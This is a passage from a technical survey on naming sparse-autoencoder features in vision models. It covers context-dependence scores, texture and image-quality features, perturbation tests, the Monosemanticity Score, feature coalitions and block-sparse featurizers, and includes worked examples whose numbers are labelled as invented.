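The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) applies the same comparison to an SAE feature. Ro and colleagues take the five images that activate feature j most strongly, make the two crops of each, and record the feature's activation on the shared patches. They scale both maps to a sum of 1 and compute

CDSⱼ = (1 / 5D) · Σ EMD(M₁, M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the two maps for an image, the sum runs over the five images, and D is the diagonal of the shared area, 13√2 ≈ 18.4 patches on this grid. A feature that stays on the same content scores 0.

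Most features in the three CLIP dictionaries have low scores, but others form separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues set a threshold for each model between the low and high scores, at 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13. Between 15% and 32% of the features score above the threshold. In the smallest model, these high-scoring features were about 50 times as active on outlier tokens as on other tokens, which supports the idea that they represent image-wide information.

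They then removed one group of features or the other from the patch vectors and trained simple classifiers on what was left:

| CLIP model | Task | All features | Without high-scoring features | Without low-scoring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | classification | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| L/14 | classification | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| L/14, larger images | classification | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
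| B/16 | segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| L/14 | segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| L/14, larger images | segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Classification is measured in percent correct, and segmentation as the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. Segmentation clearly depends on the low-scoring features, as expected if they contain local detail. But there are two to six times as many low-scoring features as high-scoring ones, so part of the drop in segmentation may come from removing more of the vector. For the model with larger images, classification improved whichever group the researchers removed, so the image-wide features can be enough to recognise what a picture shows.

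High-scoring features are hard to name because their maps are diffuse and often bright in irrelevant places. Ro and colleagues found that some of these features have top images that are broadly related, while others have less coherent ones. A word for a kind of scene may be enough if the images share one, but even a full sentence won't help if they have nothing in common. A high score isn't evidence for any particular name, but it is a good reason to distrust a name based on the map.

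Some models also have register tokens, extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to store image-wide information. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has four. Hundreds of features in their dictionary are active only on these registers and represent properties such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. These features don't appear on an activation map of the image, so one has to compare whole images to find the pattern. One other feature is active only on the CLS token, in every image. It seems only to mark that token, a role that is easy to describe but can't be seen in any image.

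### What a pure row feature would score

It would be natural to use the CDS to search for position features as well, since the crops change each patch's position in the frame. This would not work, as a short calculation shows. (Ro and colleagues do not make it. It follows from their formula, for idealised features on a 14 × 14 grid.)

Suppose a feature is equally active on all of row 6 and nowhere else. The second crop lies one patch lower, so its row 6 shows what was in row 7 of the first crop. On the shared patches, the band has moved down by exactly one row. All of the mass travels a distance of 1, so the EMD is 1 and the score is 1 / (13√2) ≈ 0.054. The other cases are similar:

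| Idealised feature | EMD in patches | CDS |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the same content in both crops | 0 | 0 |
| Active on the left half of the frame | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| Active on one row away from the edge | 1 | 0.054 |
| Active on one grid position away from the edge | √2 | 0.077 |
| At the threshold for the smallest CLIP model | 2.6 | 0.14 |

All of these features fall well below the threshold and would count as local, like features for noses and sand. The score is undefined for a feature active only on the top or bottom row, because that row lies outside the shared area in one of the two crops, which leaves the map empty.

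A researcher needs the CDS to find features whose location depends on the surroundings, and patch shuffling to find features tied to position in the frame.

### Active in one place because of another

The "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 are active everywhere except on a particular object, but they depend on that object being in the image. In a summary of their work, Fel and colleagues report that two features tend to dominate for each ImageNet class: one active on the object, such as a rabbit, and one active around it. The second looks like a background feature, but it becomes inactive if the rabbit is removed.

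To check what activates these features, Fel and colleagues covered random parts of an image and recorded the activation, using 8,000 runs per explanation. For each location, they averaged the activation over the runs in which that location was visible. The most important area was the animal itself, where the feature is not active. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence for the class over many patches helps the model when part of the object is hidden.

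An Elsewhere feature would probably have a low CDS. If the rabbit lies within the shared area, the patches around it are almost the same in both crops, and the map should barely change. So a feature may have a low score even if the evidence for it lies outside the patches where it is active.

The sentence "active outside the rabbit in pictures that contain one" describes a feature that word labels don't capture well. Whole-image methods would probably name the feature "rabbit", while crops around its strongest patches would suggest "grass". Each label leaves out half of the pattern, and adding more words would not help much.

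Han and colleagues, who traced CLIP's "Despair" feature from a bare floor back to spilled pills, also found less extreme cases. One feature seems to represent an open mouth, but it also depends on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" is a better name. The map for this feature is in roughly the right place but shows too little. In layers before the ninth, the only mismatches they found were features active solely on the CLS token. Mismatches in later layers included abstract features such as "three".

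A program that compares whole images with a list of common words could find the label "three", but someone looking at crops around the strongest patches would have little chance of finding it. For a top-row feature, the map shows the whole pattern, while the images don't help. It is therefore worth masking parts of a few images before choosing a method to name a feature, to see whether the active patches are also the ones that matter.

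## Features for texture, low-level statistics and image quality

Masking shows which parts of an image a feature depends on, but not which property of those parts matters. If the important patches show blurred brown fur, the feature may represent the fur, the colour, the direction of the hairs or the blur.

### Where these features occur

The 6,600 hand-annotated features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* give a rough map. The annotators took 200 features per layer from a classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, and sorted them into eleven categories:

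| Category | What the top images or patches have in common |
|---|---|
| Line | a straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | a geometric shape, such as a circle, within a patch |
| Colour | a consistent colour or an abrupt change of colour |
| Texture | a repeating pattern |
| Object | a concrete thing or part, such as sky or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | a high-level idea, even if no single word describes it |
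| Background | everything except the main object |
| Positional | a fixed place in the frame |
| Miscellaneous | a clear visual similarity that fits no other category |
| Polysemantic | several groups, each with its own pattern |
| Uninterpretable | nothing the annotators could identify |

In all three models, low-level features such as colours and lines dominate the early layers, and objects become more prominent later. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a similar progression in a larger CLIP model, from position, colour and simple textures to objects and then whole scenes. But texture features also appear in later layers. When the annotators traced how the classifier recognises a tabby cat, they found features for fur texture in the second and third layers, and features for animal fur and a cat's stripes in the tenth.

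The researchers also rated how interpretable the features are. For each layer, they mixed features with single neurons, 640 items in total, and judged each one "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which kind it was. Features were rated more interpretable than neurons at every depth, with the dip in the middle layers noted earlier.

Many early features look uninterpretable at first because they are active on only one or a few patches of an image, so the pattern is hard to see in a panel of whole images. The annotators could usually find it when they viewed the strongest patches in isolation. The number of features judged uninterpretable therefore depends partly on how researchers display them. For some features, the researchers saw a clear pattern in the patches but struggled to describe it concisely, so they used the images as the description.

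### Why texture strains a vocabulary

Stripes can vary continuously in width, direction, contrast and colour, and the word "striped" covers all these variations. If a dictionary has one feature for each combination of eight directions and five widths, "striped" fits all 40 features.

Something similar happens with curves. To study curve features in the classifier's second layer, the same researchers drew synthetic images with curves at different angles and recorded each feature's strongest activation at each angle. Each feature responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range. "Curve" is a correct name for all of them but doesn't distinguish between them. An angle in degrees would, but lists of common words don't contain angles.

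Computer vision researchers tried to build a vocabulary for texture long before anyone trained SAEs on image models. The Describable Textures Dataset, from 2014, sorts photographs into 47 categories such as "banded", "bubbly", "cracked", "knitted" and "veined". These words work well for typical cases, but many surfaces lie somewhere between "cracked" and "veined", and "knitted" covers both a fine jersey and a chunky scarf.

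Numbers can describe what falls between words, though most textures need many more numbers than a curve does. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of a Multi-Stream Vision-Language Framework for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2026) uses 138 numbers to describe an image's low-level statistics, including the spread of brightness values, the strength of edges and the frequency of small local patterns. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares the textures that four image generators produce from the same prompts. Some of the generators differed mostly in contrast, others in how uniform neighbouring pixels were, and no single measure of contrast or smoothness captured the differences. A feature for such a texture could have an exact numerical description that nobody can picture, so a few example patches would be more useful to most people.

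Opposite features cause a further problem for the nearest-word rule. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found pairs of features whose decoder vectors point in almost opposite directions, such as one for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines. For exactly opposite vectors,

cos(−d, T(v)) = −cos(d, T(v))

so a word with a high cosine for one feature has an equally low one for the other. If CLIP has similar pairs, the rule can't name both features "lined", even though the word fits both.

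### Shadows and depth cues

Other features have a plausible function but no everyday name. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show a DINOv2 feature that is active on the shadows of dogs and another that follows the edges of petals. They suggest that the first may help the model judge depth, but they did not test this. (Their SAE keeps each decoder vector close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. This makes the dictionary much more similar from one training run to the next, so a name for one of its features is more likely to remain useful.)

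"Shadow of a dog" describes the top images well, but it may be too narrow. The SAE was trained on ImageNet, where more than a hundred of the thousand classes are dog breeds. A feature for the shadows of four-legged animals could easily have only dogs among its top images.

The evidence is better for a group of depth features in the 32,000-feature DINOv2 dictionary. Fel and colleagues first looked for the features that contribute most when a linear model predicts distance from DINOv2's activations. They then altered the images in several ways and measured how each feature's activation changed. One filter blurred small areas to suppress shadows, another smoothed surfaces but kept the contours of objects, and a third kept mainly fine detail, which emphasises the lines of a scene's perspective. The features formed three clusters:

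- Perspective features respond to converging lines, such as the edges of a road.
- Shadow features respond to cast shadows and soft gradients of light.
- Frequency-transition features respond to abrupt changes in the amount of detail, as between a sharp subject and an out-of-focus background.

"Converging lines" and "soft shadows" are reasonable two-word names. The third family is harder to name because someone who sees a flower in front of a blurred meadow will probably say "flower" or "blurred background", while the feature responds to the change between the two. The families also overlap, since some features depend on more than one cue. The filters aren't perfectly selective because blurring away a shadow also removes fine texture. The pattern of responses across several filters is therefore more informative than the response to any one.

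Such features may not be limited to models that learn without text. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports features that seem to represent depth and perspective in SigLIP, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does. An earlier study had considered them unique to DINOv2. (Steering also produced descriptions of low-level features such as surface textures.)

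### Changing one property at a time

The filters help because they change a photograph's properties without changing its subject. In a panel of top-activating images, a property usually appears together with a particular subject. Suppose a feature responds to motion blur, and 70% of the strongly motion-blurred pictures in a dataset show sport. About six of the feature's top nine images will show sport, so "sport" will look like a good name for it. Most pictures of sport may be sharp and leave the feature inactive, but the panel doesn't include them.

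A controlled test separates the property from the subject:

1. Choose images of varied subjects, including some that don't activate the feature.
2. Make copies of each image that differ in one property, such as blur radius, JPEG quality, hue or, for synthetic patterns, spatial frequency (the number of stripes per unit of width).
3. Record the feature's activation on every copy, using the same patches each time.
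4. Plot the activation against the level of the property, with one curve per image.
5. Repeat this for other properties that could explain the top images.

With N images, the average response at level s is

r(s) = (1/N) · Σ z(Tₛ(xₙ))

where Tₛ(xₙ) is the n-th image after the change, z is the feature's activation, and the sum runs over all N images. Research on automatic quality scores uses a similar standard. In *Potential of deep features for opinion-unaware, distortion-unaware, no-reference image quality assessment* (2019), one of the main requirements is that a score should rise steadily as the distortion gets stronger, and rank copies of the same picture consistently.

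Consider two features whose top images are all soft-focus portraits. We blur three sharp photographs and get these activations (the numbers are invented):

| Blur radius in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, portrait | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Feature A, street | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Feature A, page of text | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Feature A, average | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
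| Feature B, portrait | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Feature B, street | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature B, page of text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Feature A's curve rises in the same way for all three subjects and flattens after a radius of 4. Feature B is active only on the portrait, and blur weakens its activation. The top images did not show this difference.

Feature A may respond to a lack of fine detail rather than to blur itself, since blur removes fine detail, so the name "blurry" is not yet established. Testing the feature on a sharp photograph of a cloudless sky would help decide. If the feature activates at 1.9, "little fine detail" is the better name. If it stays inactive, "blurry" becomes more plausible.

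It's important to look at the whole activation curve, not only at a correlation. A feature that prefers stripes of medium width might have activations of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 at five evenly spaced widths. The linear correlation between width and activation is then zero, even though width determines the activation. The classifier's curve features have peaks of this kind.

The type of SAE can also distort the curve. In a TopK SAE, blur can switch a feature off simply by making other features stronger. To rule this out, researchers can also plot the feature's value before the SAE discards the smaller activations.

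### Blur, scanners and compression

Many image quality properties have exact definitions. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) defines brightness as the mean luminance of an image, contrast as the standard deviation of its luminance, and sharpness as the logarithm of the variance in the output of a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Researchers can easily compute these numbers for a whole dataset and check which of them a feature correlates with. But in ordinary photographs, several properties tend to vary together. For example, pictures taken at night tend to be both dark and grainy, so a feature for grain would also correlate with darkness.

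Verbal descriptions of image distortions can be inexact. In *ExIQA* (2024), GPT-3 wrote visual attributes for different distortions, and CLIP matched them with images. The attributes for Gaussian blur included reduced clarity and a "dreamy or softened appearance". The second could also describe a misty landscape in perfect focus. If a feature's best match is "dreamy", we still don't know whether it responds to blur, mist or a style of photography.

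For many reported image-quality features, the only evidence is the set of images that activate them most. For example, Fel and colleagues found features for motion blur, lighting and lens effects on DINOv2's register tokens. These labels are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by varying blur or lighting.

Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, came closer to a controlled test. They adapted the image encoder of a vision-language model to distinguish real faces from fake ones and trained SAEs on its activations for 500 images. They then added four kinds of artifact (warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, a blurred boundary around the face and mismatched colour) to ten faces, half of them real, at eight levels of strength. They correlated each feature's activation with the strength of the artifact.

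One feature correlated with blur. Its decoder weights were strongly positive for smooth patterns and negative for fine detail, as we would expect from a blur detector. Another feature, in an earlier layer, correlated with the strength of the warping. Genuine photographs also activated the artifact-sensitive parts of the model once they contained artifacts, so these parts seem to respond to artifacts and not to fakeness in general.

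Only a few hundred of the 16,384 features had a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, and more than 80% stayed below 0.2. These counts are weak evidence because the sample was only ten faces and the paper gives average correlations of about 0.12 in one place and 0.50 in another. The blur result covers only faces with softened boundaries, and a correlation with blur alone can't distinguish blur from a general loss of detail.

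Hospitals have reason to look for features like these, because a model for tissue images may respond to the equipment as well as to the disease. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, used aligned images of 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each captured with two acquisition setups, ScanA and ScanB. Each pair shows the same tissue, so the biology is constant while the processing changes. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the activations of a pathology model, then trained a linear classifier to predict from these features which setup produced an image. They treated the features with the largest weights as specific to one setup.

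When the researchers set these features to zero before training a model to predict whether the cancer would return, the predictions transferred better to images from other setups, so some features in the dictionary do carry information about the processing. The separation was only partial because information about setup and disease overlapped.

This design finds relevant features without naming a visual property. "More active on ScanB" may be accurate, but the cause could be colour, sharpness, noise or a combination. A classifier weight also doesn't directly measure how much a feature changes, because a weakly active feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect as a strongly active one. To name a single feature, one could first measure the difference in its activation within each pair, then vary colour and sharpness separately on the ScanA images.

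Forensics researchers have also looked for the units inside a model that reveal forged images. *Forensic Reserve* (2026) mentions a method called DNA, which locates a small set of these units and confirms, by masking them, that they help detect forgeries. The masking does not show which trace each unit responds to.

No SAE study seems to have isolated an individual feature for JPEG compression. Sahoo and Junkin did not include compression among their artifacts. A detector may well become less accurate on images re-saved as JPEGs, but this would only show that compression affects the model somewhere. The effect could be spread over thousands of features, or compression could weaken features for fine texture without activating any feature for compression itself.

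Researchers looking for a feature that responds to JPEG compression should resize their images before compressing them. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block less precisely at lower quality, which removes fine detail and can leave visible edges between blocks. Shrinking a large compressed photograph to the model's input size also shrinks the blocks, and the edges may vanish. With resizing done first, each patch in a model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels contains exactly four blocks. DINOv2's patches are 14 by 14 pixels, so the block edges fall in different places from patch to patch.

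The test also needs blurred copies for comparison, since compression and blur both remove fine detail. A feature whose activation rises with both probably represents the loss of detail. A feature that better fits the name "JPEG artifacts" would respond more strongly as the quality setting falls, stay inactive on blurred copies, and weaken when a filter smooths away the block edges.

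## Features that mix several concepts

A polysemantic feature responds to unrelated things, whereas blur and compression are related because both remove fine detail. Features can also combine concepts in other ways, and a one-word name is misleading in a different way in each case.

### Four kinds of mixture

| Mixture | The feature is active on | Likely name | What the name hides |
|---|---|---|---|
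| Unrelated concepts | cellphones, and also rulers | "cellphone" | the rulers |
| Conjunction | surfaces that are both brown and spotted | "spotted" | Dalmatians leave the feature inactive |
| Attributes that occur together | pictures of tennis, most of them with a ball | "ball" | the feature may respond to the court or the players |
| Slice of a continuous range | hues between yellow and red | "orange" | the hue continues in neighbouring features |

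The brown-and-spotted feature and the orange one are invented, while the other two have real counterparts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP neuron that is active on a wide range of objects, from cellphones to rulers. Researchers train SAEs in large part to separate such mixtures, but some polysemantic features remain in the dictionaries. These features can still pass a test of coherence, because someone who has seen the cellphones and rulers will recognise another ruler.

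The tennis example comes from Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They searched a dictionary of 2,048 features for the best match to the label "sports ball" in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The four images that most activate the matching feature all relate to tennis, but one has no visible ball.

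A larger panel of top images would probably reveal the rulers. To test the other mixtures, we need images that the panel doesn't contain. A plain brown horse and a Dalmatian would show that neither brown nor spots are enough on their own. We also need a ball on a lawn and a court without a ball for the tennis feature, and copies of one picture in different hues for the orange feature.

### What the Monosemanticity Score measures

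Nobody can run these checks by hand on a whole dictionary, so Pach and colleagues introduced an automatic measure, the Monosemanticity Score (MS). It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m in a large dataset. ãₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings in a separate image model, usually DINOv2. A pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly.

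To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed crowdworkers two sets of images, each from a different neuron, and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. They asked 1,000 such questions and took the majority of three answers to each. The majority chose the set from the neuron with the higher score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

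SAE features score much higher than CLIP's own neurons. In each of five CLIP layers, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, and 1.00 in the widest SAEs. Some of this difference probably comes from sparsity alone. A raw neuron has some value on every image, so almost all pairs of images count toward its score, which is therefore close to the average similarity of two random pictures. An SAE feature is zero on most images, and if it is active on just two nearly identical photographs, its score is close to 1.

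A high score means that the images look alike, which is not the same as the feature representing one concept. Consider three invented features, each equally active on ten images and inactive on the rest:

| Active on | Similarity of each pair | MS | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tennis matches | 0.8 | 0.80 | unclear |
| Eight cellphones and two rulers | 0.8 within a group, 0.1 between groups | 0.55 | two |
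| Ten very different yellow objects | 0.3 | 0.30 | one |

For the second feature, 29 of the 45 pairs lie within a group and 16 between groups, which gives (29 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.1) / 45 ≈ 0.55. The only feature that clearly represents a single concept has the lowest score. The tennis feature has the highest, although we can't tell from the images whether it responds to balls, rackets or courts.

The user study does not help with this problem, because the crowdworkers also judged sets of images. Dictionaries may even score higher for cutting a range into thin slices, because the images within a thin slice are more alike. This could be one reason wider SAEs scored higher.

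Averages over a dictionary are even less informative. Klotz and colleagues found that the average score barely changed when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, though they acknowledge that the score is meant to compare single features, not whole SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues' patch-token SAEs averaged at most 0.11. They found no clear correlation between this score and how well verbal explanations predicted activations.

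### Matching a concept to several features

Klotz and colleagues start with a concept that people have already labelled in a set of images, then look for the features that are active on the same images. They use two datasets, CUB, which has labels for 312 bird attributes such as crown colour or breast pattern, and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object.

They treat a feature as simply on or off for each image. Its precision is the share of its active images that have the attribute, and its recall is the share of images with the attribute on which it is active. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). One-to-one matching gives each attribute the single feature with the highest F1. Their alternative builds a coalition of features:

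1. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the attribute, giving more weight to precision than to recall.
2. Remove the images on which this feature is active from the list of images still to explain.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the remaining images, and count the coalition as active whenever at least one member is.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the coalition's F1, or when the coalition reaches its maximum size, normally three.

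Suppose images 1 to 6 show birds with a striped breast, and image 7 shows a bird without one:

| | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Feature B | 4, 5, 7 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Coalitions consistently matched the attributes better than single features, for four SAE designs on both datasets and for both CLIP and DINOv2. Using more features raises the chance of a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets with the same procedure. Removing the explained images at each step also improved the match. When they instead took the ten features with the best individual scores, one SAE's adjusted score on COCO was 0.16, compared with 0.40 for coalitions of up to ten. Even the coalitions scored well below simple classifiers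 trained on the original embeddings, so a few on-or-off features leave out much of the information about the attributes.

When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per attribute, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. Naming each of these features separately could easily hide the attribute they share. If feature A is active on sparrows with striped breasts and feature B mostly on thrushes with similar markings, a nearest-word rule might name them "sparrow" and "thrush". Anyone who searched the names for "striped" would then conclude that the dictionary has no feature for stripes.

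Features can also be broader than a single attribute. The best coalition for "orange upperparts" mostly retrieved birds with orange underparts, so it seems to represent the colour but not its location. Klotz and colleagues suggest that attributes such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow and differ in their other features.

The procedure is not well suited to concepts that the SAE has divided into components. The paper's example is a "striped belly", which the SAE divides into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. A coalition of these two features would be active on every striped bird and every visible belly, because it is active whenever either member is. To represent a striped belly, it would have to require both. One formula in the paper does combine the members with "and", but the algorithm uses "or". We therefore learn more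 from the results about concepts that the SAE has divided by type of bird or scene than about those it has divided into components.

### Changing one attribute in the image

A coalition can match an attribute without representing it. If the birds with striped breasts in a dataset all belong to a few species, features for these species will match "striped breast" very well. Klotz and colleagues tested whether a coalition tracks the attribute itself by editing photographs with an image generator. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, they changed one attribute, for instance from a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird, its pose and the background the same. In 2,534 pairs of COCO pictures, they removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella.

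They then checked whether the matched coalitions switched on or off. For each pair, a coalition's response is +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Δadd is the average response of the coalitions for attributes that the edits added, and Δrem is the average response of the coalitions for attributes that the edits removed. If every edit from solid to spotted switched the "spotted" coalition on and the "solid" one off, the score, Δadd − Δrem, would be 1 − (−1) = 2. For COCO, the maximum is 1 because the edits only remove objects. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

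The edits are imperfect. The researchers inspected a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic check and rejected about 10% of them. Coalitions for attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO.

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings of birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, both scores improved up to about 500 to 1,000 features, after which the TAPAScore fell for three of the four designs. So larger dictionaries can have features that match the labels better but respond less reliably when the attribute changes.

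One possible explanation is that a larger dictionary has room for more specific features, such as those for single species. These features predict a striped breast accurately in ordinary photographs but stay inactive when someone paints stripes on another bird. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The finding does not hold in every case. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and one design got its best scores on birds with the largest dictionaries. The SAEs were also all small and trained only on CUB or COCO, so the best size for an SAE trained on millions of varied images could be very different.

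### Subspaces and manifolds as the unit

Some researchers think the problem is treating each direction as a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts are continuous and that models represent them as manifolds (curved shapes with few dimensions). Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, forming a circle.

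An SAE might cut such a circle into slices because doing so makes its activations sparser. Suppose the model represents a hue with angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). Activations can't be negative, so an SAE could use four features, one for each direction along the two axes. Most hues would then require two active features, with activations that add up to as much as 1.41. With twelve features spaced 30° apart, every hue is within 15° of one of them. A single active feature then recovers at least cos² 15° ≈ 93% of the vector's squared length, with an activation of at most 1. The twelve slices give a lower loss when the training objective puts enough weight on sparsity.

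The best name for the whole circle is "hue", but that doesn't describe any of the twelve features well. A word list would probably label them "red", "orange", "yellow" and so on, with several labeled "green" or "blue". Each name would be roughly right, but the list wouldn't show that the features belong together.

Bhalla and colleagues call this outcome shattering if each feature covers its own part of the manifold, and dilution if many features overlap. They trained five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. For example, some of the features for years responded to years ten apart, and so represented the last digit, while others represented the decade. They warn that someone who inspects one such feature alone may find no meaning in it, or a spurious one.

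The evidence for image models comes from block-sparse featurizers. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace each feature with a block of several directions:

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

Here D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g is a short list of coordinates instead of a single activation. For each input, the featurizer keeps only the k blocks whose z_g has the largest norm. The norm indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which version of it. A block for hue could therefore have one name plus a position on the colour circle.

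In the image classifier InceptionV1, each neuron or SAE feature for curves is specific to an angle, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that is active for curves at every orientation. To find blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting, they rendered twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun. One block followed the amount of light on the object, regardless of what the object was, and another followed the amount of cast shadow. "Lighting" is a good name for the first block, whereas an SAE would probably need many features to cover light in different regions and at different intensities.

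Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block in DINOv3 used only about three. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) supports the case for blocks through tests on artificial data whose true concepts were known. Its method captured a 16-dimensional concept using, on average, 1.2 blocks of width 16 or 2.1 blocks of width 8.

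But blocks can also mix concepts. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested them on artificial data with 128 known concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. A single block sometimes contained up to three unrelated straight-line concepts. A block that uses three dimensions may therefore represent one three-dimensional concept or three one-dimensional concepts, and the number of dimensions alone isn't enough to tell which.

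Some concepts were also split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete for a concept, raised the share of well-recovered concepts from 77% to 90%. In blocks trained on DINOv3 and CLIP, most concepts were still spread over several blocks.

### Better dictionaries and repeated training

Another response is to keep single directions and train the dictionary better. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values, or seeds, can learn quite different dictionaries. If a feature appears in only one run, its name may describe an accident of training.

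In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this instability to the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in a single step. In one test on artificial data, they kept a trained dictionary fixed and optimised the activations separately for each input, which raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, therefore drops the encoder and optimises the activations this way throughout training.

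Consistency between two dictionaries is measured by pairing their features so that the decoder vectors are as similar as possible, then comparing both the vectors and the activations. Across two image models and two language models, ConSDL's vectors were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE designs, and its activations were 35.9% more consistent. On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Methods with more consistent dictionaries also tended to recover more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90.

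This is good evidence that better training can remove some accidental mixtures. But every concept in the artificial data is a single direction and occurs independently of the others. So we can't tell from these results what ConSDL would do with hue, which forms a circle, or tennis, which involves concepts that always occur together.

Bhalla and colleagues explain the instability differently. If a concept is a manifold, it can be divided in many equally good ways, and each run may produce a different one. In the hue example, we could rotate all twelve features by 15° without making the reconstruction any worse. Every feature would still have a counterpart in the other dictionary with a cosine of 0.97, so the two dictionaries would count as consistent by the usual measure. But a feature centred on orange in one run might fall between features centred on reddish orange and yellowish orange in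 the other.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-sparse featurizers with different seeds. Each of the 128 concepts had its own block in at least one run, but some were split or lost in other runs. Since the featurizer could capture each concept, part of the instability must come from training, even when the featurizer suits the data.

A feature that recurs across seeds may also mix several concepts. Suppose balls and courts always appear together, and the model represents them as two perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate features would need activations that add up to 2, while one merged feature could reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Since the merged feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, we would expect it in every run. Splitting it would lower the SAE's loss only if some images showed balls and courts separately.

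Labels can supply some of the missing information. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) use outlines of labelled objects to choose the starting directions of their blocks and to guide training. They then used a language model to compare pairs of images that strongly activate the same block. The model identified a specific shared meaning, such as an object, part or material, in 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 67.9% for a version that used the labels during training but not to choose the starting directions.

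The method also helped somewhat with objects whose labels the researchers had withheld. The best single block for each category detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for the other version, with similar false alarm rates. However, people had already named and outlined these categories, and few datasets have comparable labels for textures, lighting or compression artifacts.

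## Open-ended descriptions from example images and from steering

A language model that accepts images can describe textures, lighting and artifacts without labels or a word list. Researchers either show the model a feature's top-activating images and ask what they have in common, or add the feature's decoder vector to the activations for a blank image and ask what the picture shows. Both methods can produce phrases that no vocabulary contains. But wrong descriptions are just as fluent as correct ones, and the usual scores for checking them work worst on the features that are hardest to name.

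### Captioning the top images

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, trained an SAE with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a language model that accepts images. They then used a larger model of the same family, with 72 billion parameters, to describe the features:

1. Run 46,684 images through the smaller model and average each feature's activation over the 576 image tokens.
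2. Take the five images with the highest averages.
3. Black out everything except the patches where the feature is most active.
4. Give the masked images to the larger model and ask for a short description of what the visible regions share.
5. Shorten the answer with another language model, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks" to "Train tracks".

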